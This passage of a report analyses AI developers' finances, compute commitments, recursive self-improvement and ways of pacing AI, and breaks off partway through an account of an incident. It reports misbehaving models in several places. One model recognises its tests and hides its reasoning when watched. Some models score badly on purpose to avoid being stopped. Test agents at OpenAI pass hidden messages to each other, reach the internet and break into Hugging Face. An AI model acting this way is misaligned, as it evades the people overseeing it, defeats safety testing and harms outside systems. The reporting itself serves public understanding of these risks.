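| OpenAI's revenue, same quarter | About $10 billion | One unnamed source |
| OpenAI's operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion | One unnamed source |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of November | About $50 billion | Unnamed sources |
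| Cash OpenAI will use up in 2026 | $45 billion | Unnamed sources |

Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. OpenAI's was close to $50 billion at the end of September, as its finance chief, Sarah Friar, later confirmed in an interview. Some reports that month had put it at nearly $70 billion, a figure that included money belonging to OpenAI's partners. Annualised revenue was still about $50 billion two months later, nearly 20 per cent below OpenAI's own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

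If the reported figures are right, OpenAI spent about $2.10 for every dollar it earned in the third quarter, while Anthropic spent about $1.03. Anthropic could nearly have covered its spending without new investors, but OpenAI depends on investors who expect it to earn far more later. OpenAI has forecast revenue of $105 billion for 2027, three times its revenue for 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). To reach that, OpenAI would need its annualised revenue in 2027 to average more than twice its November level.

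### How developers divide their compute

Developers use compute to serve customers, run experiments, and carry out the final training run of each model they release. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that at most 27 per cent of this went to serving paying customers and at least 66 per cent to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Free access accounted for the remainder. A year earlier, serving paying customers had taken up to 44 per cent of a much smaller total.

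The filing does not separate final runs from experiments, but Epoch AI has made estimates for OpenAI. It put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024, based on reported projections, and guessed that GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than $500 million to train. On these figures, a flagship model would have used less than a tenth of the research budget. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* likewise found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If Anthropic's research divides in the same way, a dollar it spends on compute contributes about six or seven cents to a final run. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two companies in different years.

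Experiments still affect the pace of progress, because researchers use them to find better methods. The final training run can even shrink while ability grows. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had used about 100 times more compute for each numbered generation of GPT, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern.

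The reason is a change in how developers train models. In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In *post-training*, developers adjust it to be useful, for example by having it attempt problems and rewarding correct solutions. Until 2024, they typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then made post-training much more effective. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by cutting pre-training to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million.

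OpenAI would probably have got an even better result by applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But each experiment on a large model takes more time and compute, and the company also lacked enough good practice problems. Anthropic's models were ahead at programming, and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI chose a smaller model it could finish sooner. Competition therefore led to a smaller training run in this case, though it usually leads to larger ones.

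The saving may not last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at one hundredth of pre-training compute, it catches up after eight months and is a large part of total training compute from then on. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but there is no public compute figure to check the forecast against.

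### How commitments make slowing costly

Developers usually have to order compute long before they know how much they will need. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). By 10 November 2026 it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases running to 2045, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

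Anthropic can pay the first year's bills from its savings. Its cash at the end of September, plus the proceeds of the listing and the private sale, comes to about $237 billion, more than three times those bills. The remaining $381 billion falls due between October 2027 and December 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at $68 billion a year, so the contracts it has signed make sense only if it keeps growing fast.

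Some of those contracts are easier to leave than others. Anthropic can leave a deal worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, on 90 days' notice once its first periods end in early 2027, but it owes Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses the machines. About 80 per cent of the $518 billion in commitments that Reuters reported in September either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

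Electricity contracts can run even longer. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner would reopen it. A company with such a contract has to pay for the power even if it wants fewer data centres.

Borrowing gives banks and suppliers a stake as well. In October 2026 Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the equipment, and Broadcom will cover any shortfall below 72.5 per cent of the debt. For example, if $40 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $15 billion, Broadcom pays $14 billion to bring the lenders to $29 billion, and they lose the other $11 billion. Broadcom could lose up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News'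 *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

Under another agreement, Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom to help pay its leases, normally at 9 per cent interest. If it misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13 per cent, which would add $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount. A slowdown that reduced Anthropic's sales could therefore also raise its borrowing costs.

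These contracts require Anthropic to pay for machines but not to train models on them, so it could use them to run existing models for customers. Research took most of its compute in early 2026, while customers wanted more than the company could supply. Moving some of the research compute to customers would probably have raised revenue for a while, but in the long run Anthropic would lose those customers to rivals that kept training. A limit on all developers would largely remove that risk, and they could keep paying their bills as long as people still wanted today's models. Commitments are therefore a much stronger obstacle to one company slowing down, or to switching off data centres, than to a common limit on training.

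Public investors will also add pressure, though they cannot force Anthropic to change. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's seven co-founders hold a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and that a trust without a financial interest elects most of the board. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to pace training for as long as safety required and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But shareholders can sell, and if the share price fell, it would be more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

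Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus less favourably in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. By his account, Anthropic will limit the pace of frontier development only if the whole industry does, and it told investors that it would lose to rivals unless it used AI to improve AI. That is compatible with Amodei's promise as long as safety and competitiveness do not conflict. OpenAI, which hopes to go public in 2027, has similar reasons to keep releasing models and has smaller cash reserves.

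### Supply limits

Companies cannot always get chips and data centres immediately, even when they have the money. Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. In the third quarter, Anthropic needed more compute than it had booked, so it rented $5.0 billion worth at short notice, at a much higher price than under its long-term contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company gave this short-term rental as one of two main reasons for its loss, along with a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

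The same quarter shows how scarcity weakens the loop. Anthropic's compute costs for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). This implies that it spent about $9.8 billion on compute in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, and earned about $1.73 for each dollar of that spending, down from $2.08 in the second quarter. One quarter is not enough to establish a trend, and short-term rent may fall as Anthropic's own capacity arrives.

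**Power.** If each of the 200,000 chips in the earlier example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the run needs 280 megawatts. Over 100 days it uses 672 gigawatt-hours, which cost about $47 million at $70 per megawatt-hour. That is a twentieth of the chip rent, so developers can afford to pay more for electricity. Their problem is getting a connection, because power lines, transformers and gas turbines can take years to obtain and local opposition may add to the delay. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users.

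An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked beside its processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and a new factory takes years to build. Without enough memory, Nvidia cannot deliver more finished chips, however much its customers offer to pay. Memory makers lost a lot of money in past gluts, so they have reason to build fewer factories than AI companies would like.

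Suppose that, starting from the $960 million run, training compute grows fivefold each year while chips deliver 40 per cent more computation per dollar each year. The cost of a run would then rise about 3.6-fold a year, to some $12 billion after two years and $156 billion after four. Planned capital spending by the four large companies is growing less than twofold a year. Developers could make up the difference for a time by using more of their chips for a single run, but that would leave fewer for customers and experiments. Fivefold growth is therefore very unlikely to last until 2030 unless AI revenue grows enormously.

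Each further gain also takes several times as much compute as the last. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of ability, a developer that has trained a $100 million model must spend $1 billion for the next step, then $10 billion, then $100 billion. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow checked whether such gains still appear. He used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to relate pre-training compute to test scores, then predicted how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given ten times the compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. Larger runs still improved models, but researchers had found cheaper ways to get the same improvement.

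Without better methods and chips, steady progress in AI ability would require exponentially rising spending. These improvements reduce the cost of each step of progress, and AI that speeds up research might reduce it faster.

### Whether larger runs will happen and pay

Developers can afford a larger run than any publicly known one. The $960 million run in the example would cost less than a week of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was planned for about 400,000 newer chips, each with a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If all of them trained one model at 40 per cent of peak for 100 days, they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, seven times the estimate for Grok 4.

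Developers' past behaviour makes it less certain that they will use their chips for larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. At fivefold growth a year, they would have used about 56 times as much. Models still became much more capable. The best reason to expect larger runs is that the savings from post-training should run out while the stock of chips keeps growing. This is plausible, but a developer that finds another way to improve models with little compute could again prefer a smaller model.

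A larger model may also fail to earn back its cost. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 times its price for GPT-4o, partly because large models are expensive to run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster. But a company can also distil a large model into smaller ones without ever selling the large one, whose value would then appear in the smaller models' sales.

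Serving AI to customers can clearly be profitable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers, and 66 cents after also paying for partners' fees and marketing. Whether this income can pay for research and the computing capacity on order depends on how long each model stays ahead. Epoch AI notes in its review of 2025 that models small enough for a personal computer catch up with the frontier in less than a year, so a developer that stops improving its models would soon compete with free software.

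### If investors lose confidence

Many investors already doubt that this spending will pay off. The large technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting their third-quarter results, with Alphabet down about 13 per cent. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after seeking $1.4 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). *The Wall Street Journal* puts OpenAI's computing bill to the end of the decade at about $750 billion, 15 times its annualised revenue. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects Anthropic to return to profit for a quarter or two and then lose money again.

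Demand has nevertheless grown quickly. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39 per cent in a year, and revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose 48 per cent. Anthropic's shares rose more than 34 per cent on their first day of trading. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investor quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), thinks the market is leaving a period of buying "compute at any cost" and will now judge companies by what they do with that compute. This change could slow the growth of training runs even without a crash, because investors would favour cheaper models and paying customers.

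Even a severe bust would not return AI to an earlier stage, since the chips would still exist. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute is 100 units at the end of 2026, up from 40 a year earlier, each dollar buys 40 per cent more compute in 2027, and owners retire no chips. The table shows how the stock would change under different levels of spending. The starting figures are invented, but the growth rates are close to recent ones.

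| Spending on chips in 2027 | Stock at the end of 2027 | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 80 per cent | 251 | 151 per cent |
| Stays the same | 184 | 84 per cent |
| Falls by half | 142 | 42 per cent |
| Stops | 100 | None |

If spending fell by half, the stock of compute would still grow by 42 per cent a year, doubling in about two years instead of nine months. That slowdown would be larger than most safety advocates' concrete proposals would cause, but developers would still have more compute each year.

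A possible AI bust is usually compared to the telecommunications bust of 2001 and 2002. Companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, and others bought or rented the cable cheaply for years afterwards. AI chips lose their value much faster than cable because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A glut of chips would therefore help buyers for a few years at most. In that time, a developer with cash could rent a bankrupt rival's machines at a low price and train a larger model than it had planned. Anthropic and Microsoft are better placed to do this than OpenAI. A bust might therefore leave fewer frontier developers, each with a larger share of the chips.

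Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School warns that suppliers' guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would owe lenders billions just as orders for its chips collapsed. Banks might then refuse to finance data centres even for sound companies, and spending could fall much further than Anthropic's failure would justify.

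A bust in AI investment would be a poor substitute for deliberate pacing. Its timing would depend on investors' confidence rather than on how dangerous models had become, and it could end as suddenly as it began. Companies short of money might cut safety research or release models with less testing to bring in revenue. Governments that wanted the technology for military reasons could keep funding it, and China's developers rely less on American investors. But a bust would also disprove the claim that the present pace is inevitable. The pace depends on a few hundred large investors and lenders who expect AI to earn them more than it costs, and they could change their minds without any new law or treaty.

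## Whether AI research done by AI speeds itself up

Investors influence the pace of AI because research takes people and chips, and both cost money. They would have less influence if AI did the research. Each model would help produce a better one sooner, and progress could speed up even if spending stayed level. The statistician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. But ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If this happens quickly enough, progress will slow down even with AI doing the research.

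### When progress feeds on itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out which effect wins. They start from a standard model of innovation. Let A be *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to reach a given level of ability. A simple version of the model is

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

R is research effort. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises. If effort stays constant and β is positive, growth slows. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites a well-known study which found that in many industries, research effort kept rising while each unit of it achieved less. Progress can still accelerate if effort rises faster than the difficulty.

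AI makes research effort depend on A. Suppose R = H × A^k, where H is what people and chips contribute, and k measures how strongly better algorithms add to research effort by producing better models. Then

growth rate of A = H^λ × A^(λk − β)

With H constant, growth speeds up only if λk/β, the strength of the loop, is greater than 1. The table shows how many months each successive doubling of A would take if λ and β were both 1 and the first doubling took eight months, which is close to the recent pace.

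| Strength of the loop | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 | 10.6 | 24 | 97 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings would take only about 62 months, so A would become infinite in just over five years. Nothing real can become infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then. Cunningham and colleagues use the weaker term *self-sustaining acceleration* for progress that speeds up without more people or chips.

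Some researchers avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because its meaning varies. Some people apply it to any use of AI in AI research, and others only to research done without people. Two of these researchers explain in a research note for METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, that this has caused a lot of confusion. People may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the process has begun, because they define it differently.

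The investment loop, in which revenue from better models pays for more chips, can strengthen the research loop. In the economists' model, the strengths of the two loops add up, so a research loop of 0.6 through algorithms and an investment loop of 0.5 would together pass the threshold, although neither would alone. The investment loop is slower because companies have to sell the models and then build the data centres.

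### A first estimate of its strength

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from three numbers. The first is λ/β, the return to research. They put it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while the number of researchers and the compute for experiments have also roughly tripled. The second is how much a model's ability rises with efficiency. When efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points. The third is how much each extra point adds to research effort. The loop reaches the threshold if each point adds at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

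Nobody has measured the third number well. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI may not have helped programmers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which makes the strength of the loop about 0.6. The economists think the engineers overestimated their gains, but they also think each extra point now helps more than it used to.

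A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot without causing an explosion, as long as people and chips keep increasing. If H grows steadily, the loop eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − G), where G is the loop's strength. If G is 0.6, AI would eventually improve about two and a half times as fast as it would without the loop.

### What Anthropic measured

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development AI performs, on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no person is involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic classified its research using Slack messages and other work records, and found that Claude led 26 per cent of it in August, up from less than 1 per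 cent in February. AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of it reached AL5.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If staff kept doing the same 100 tasks and agents took on 35 more that nobody would otherwise have done, AI would lead 26 per cent of the total, even though the extra tasks might add very little. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, although the figure could help or hurt the company because it impresses investors and alarms regulators.

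A chart published by OpenAI and reproduced by Willison shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, a year of 250 working days would come to $150,000, as much as many engineers earn. OpenAI presumably thinks the agents are worth the money, but the chart doesn't measure their benefit.

### METR's investigation

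Better evidence came on 5 November, when METR published the results of an 11-week study inside Anthropic. Its researchers interviewed staff and studied internal data, including test scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times.

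The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain.

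If the pace has settled at 1.9 times its old level and AI caused all of the change, the formula above gives a loop strength of 1 − 1/1.9, or 0.47. If AI caused 80 per cent of the change, the strength is about 0.4. The range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to strengths of 0.23 to 0.67. All of these are below the threshold of 1 and fairly close to the economists' estimate from other data. But the pace may not have settled. If the loop were stronger than 1, the pace would also double at some point and then keep rising, and a single year of data is not enough to rule that out.

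Anthropic's earlier estimates, reported that autumn, were lower, with accelerations of at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. The apparent upward trend is partly due to METR's inclusion of newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who change their minds against their own forecasts are more believable than those who find what they expected. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

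The report has serious limits. Its index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much better the models are at other work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. And Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He may be right, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own researchers partly disagreed on the question. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

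### Why faster researchers do not mean equally fast research

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The economists' threshold for AI research to speed itself up is a 15 per cent increase in research effort per point, or a doubling every 4.5 points. If the newer model was less than 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, the employees' estimates, taken literally, would exceed that threshold.

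There are good reasons not to take the poll results literally. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought. In a review published in May, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Speeding up one person's work also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI did half of the work on a project 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the project would finish only 1.85 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would only double the project's speed until people found a way to hand over the rest of the work. The 1.85 figure is close to what METR measured, though this may be a coincidence.

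Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into it when Claude was writing most of the code and human review became the constraint. A similar limit applies to the algorithms themselves. If part of a training program already runs at 50 per cent of the hardware's peak speed, research can at most double that part's speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever it is good at and is then held up by the rest.

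*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, by Cunningham and Shetty (2026), compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. The robot helps a lot at first, but less as the remaining apples get higher. METR tested this with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with each 1 per cent taking roughly 16 hours of work, according to The Decoder. At that rate, the whole gain would have taken about 5,600 hours. Six AI models then tried to improve on a late version, each with a budget of up to $10,000, and contributed little. The result suggests that AI agents working alone were still weak where people had already found the easy improvements. But METR ran the test before Anthropic finished its autumn models.

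Limited compute could also weaken the loop. AI can propose many more experiments than a company has chips to run, and some improvements to algorithms only help in very large training runs, so they would contribute less if compute stopped growing. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the investigation and had little confidence in this conclusion.

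### The trend outside the companies

Public models show much less acceleration. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the rate since 2024, which was itself faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later data. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of an acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. People invented reasoning models, so the earlier acceleration does not show that AI was speeding up its own development.

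Both sets of figures can be right. METR counted one company's unreleased models, on that company's tests. If Anthropic's acceleration is real, public scores should start to rise faster as it and its rivals release such models. If they don't, the most likely explanation is that the internal tests measured something narrower than general ability.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd suggested another outside check, the price of compute. He argued that if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, chips should become more expensive to rent because each one does more valuable work. He saw signs that prices might be rising. But rising demand from ordinary customers would also raise prices, so price is a weak test by itself.

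### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree partly because they predict different events. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "Automated Coder", which it defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach that point and still need people to choose what to research. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had revised its measure of the length of tasks AI can complete.

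Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR study from August 2025, in which experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) estimated the chance that *effective compute* would grow three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI companies value AI above all their human engineers | Median of mid-2028 |
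| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | An AI system could build its own successor without people | 60 per cent by the end of 2028 |
| Experts, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 20 per cent by 2029 |
| Superforecasters, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 8 per cent by 2029 |

The superforecasters' 8 per cent now looks low. Scores on the Epoch index rise roughly in step with the logarithm of effective compute, so METR's result implies that Anthropic's effective compute is already growing about twice as fast as before. The top of METR's range is the threefold increase. But the result covers only one company and one index, and the forecasts by Clark and Kokotajlo are about something harder to achieve. At the time of METR's report, Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that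 AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

### What a strong loop would mean for a slowdown

While the loop's strength is below 1, the pace of progress still depends on how fast people add researchers and chips, so the equations do not support the view of many accelerationists that the loop makes stopping AI hopeless. The loop multiplies the effect of slowing that growth as well as the effect of speeding it up. At a strength of 0.5, progress is twice as fast as it would be without the loop. Halving the growth of people and chips would eventually halve that pace, which removes twice as much progress as the same cut would have removed before AI did any research.

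Above the threshold, keeping people and chips constant would no longer prevent acceleration. Reducing them would still help, but how much depends on the loop's strength. If λ and β are 1, as in the table, and A would otherwise double in eight months, halving the people and chips would halve the growth rate at once. At a strength of 1.2, growth would return to its old rate after A had doubled five more times, which would take about five years. At a strength of 2, it would return after one doubling, which would take 16 months. The accelerationist conclusion therefore requires a loop well above the threshold, but the best current estimates are around half the threshold.

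Safety advocates draw the opposite lesson from the same loop and argue that people should act before it becomes self-sustaining. Their argument needs only a fair chance that this will happen, and Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The same restriction would achieve more before that point than after it. If growth spurts soon run out, however, there will be more time than these advocates fear, and the deaths that delay causes will weigh more heavily against an early pause.

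An acceleration limited to easily checked tasks would still be dangerous. Those tasks include programming, mathematics and breaking into computers, where an attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked. Medical treatments are harder to check because patients take months or years to respond. A narrow acceleration could therefore bring the risks of advanced AI before the cures that accelerationists expect from it.

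AI can speed up safety research as well. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute, and about 12 per cent of the compute for research carried out by AI. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that work which helped safety and capability equally was counted as capability work, so these shares are low estimates. If AI doubled the speed of both safety and capability research, safety researchers would keep up as well as they do now. But the people who review their findings, write laws and install updates would have half as long to respond to each new model.

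## Ways of slowing AI, and what happened when companies paused

People who want more time to respond to each new model have to decide what to restrict. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has worked out what pacing would mean. He expects the speed of AI progress to alarm politicians soon. If nobody has prepared a careful method by then, he thinks they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down one or two laboratories. The table lists six methods proposed or tried so far.

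| Method | What it restricts | Who could check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Company restraint | Whatever the company chooses | The company, and any outsiders it lets in |
| Safety checkpoints | Further work on a model that has dangerous abilities | Independent auditors or a government body |
| A rising ceiling on compute | The size of training runs | Inspectors, chipmakers and data-centre owners |
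| Limits on AI-run research | What AI systems may do to develop new AI | Evaluators inside the company |
| Delayed release | Sale or publication of finished models | Anyone, since releases are public |
| A ban by treaty | Training of advanced models in every country that signs | Inspectors and intelligence agencies |

### How each method can fail

A company can stop a training run the same afternoon it decides to, without waiting for a law. It also decides when to start again, and it falls behind any rivals that carry on in the meantime. Rodriguez adds that a pause will set a company back further if AI takes over research. A month's pause now gives rivals about a month's lead, but if their AI systems did research three times as fast, the same pause would put the company three months behind.

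**Checkpoints** let companies build freely until a model shows a dangerous ability, such as finding unknown flaws in software that billions of people use. The company must then prove that it can control the model before making it more capable. Rodriguez likes the idea because the delay lasts only as long as the problem does, but she doubts that anyone can prove such control. She says that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as GPT-6, recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. She says the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If a model recognises half of its tests and behaves well in those, testers will see only half of its true rate of misbehaviour. A checkpoint also takes effect only once the dangerous model exists, when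 thieves could steal it or it might try to escape.

A ceiling on training compute takes effect earlier, and inspectors could look for the chips, buildings and power supply that a large run needs. But a ceiling restricts less each year as methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, so a run of fixed size matches one that used 2.8 times as much compute a year earlier. To stop progress completely, a regulator would have to cut the ceiling by almost two thirds each year. A fixed ceiling would still slow progress, to about 40 per cent of its former speed if the compute used in training runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year and ability rises with the logarithm of compute multiplied by efficiency.

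Leicht thinks companies could easily game limits on inputs such as compute. For example, a developer could have a finished model write practice problems for its successor and record the work as serving customers.

Limits on AI-run research would target the loop in which AI helps build better AI. A rule might cap the compute that AI agents use for research, or require a person to approve each experiment. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Only people with access to a company's records could tell the difference, and a company close to the limit would have a reason to attribute an AI's decisions to employees.

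Regulators could instead limit how much more capable models become in a given period. This is the closest option to what advocates of pacing want, but it requires a reliable measure of ability. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. According to Rodriguez, researchers have caught models deliberately scoring badly on tests after inferring that a high score would stop their deployment. A limit based on test scores would have to account for this.

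Delayed release is the easiest method to check. Musk seems to favour it. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new abilities from the public. However, a company can still use an unreleased model to build its next one.

A treaty could slow AI development in every country that signs it, if the signatories could detect cheating. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. Dario Amodei has proposed four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. He bases the third level, a speed limit on self-improving AI, on the SALT agreements between the United States and the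 Soviet Union. Those agreements capped missiles, which satellites can count, but satellites cannot measure how fast an AI model is improving.

The strictest treaty might therefore be the easiest to verify. If countries agreed to switch off their large AI data centres, satellites could look for heat and a power supply. If a treaty let the data centres keep running existing models for customers, inspectors would have to go inside to see what the chips were doing. The strictest treaty would also cost the most, because the data centres could no longer serve those customers. Mint gives the usual objection to any pause, that the United States and China are too afraid of falling behind each other to sustain one.

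### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to May, when the company was training several research models it did not intend to release. It had cut most of the agents off from one another and from the internet. On 12 May an agent left a note for others in a shared software store, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of activity that month, but the managers handling the security response in July did not know how much the agents were communicating.

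On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the store crashed it. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' message board, and then restarted the company's cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had created another board.

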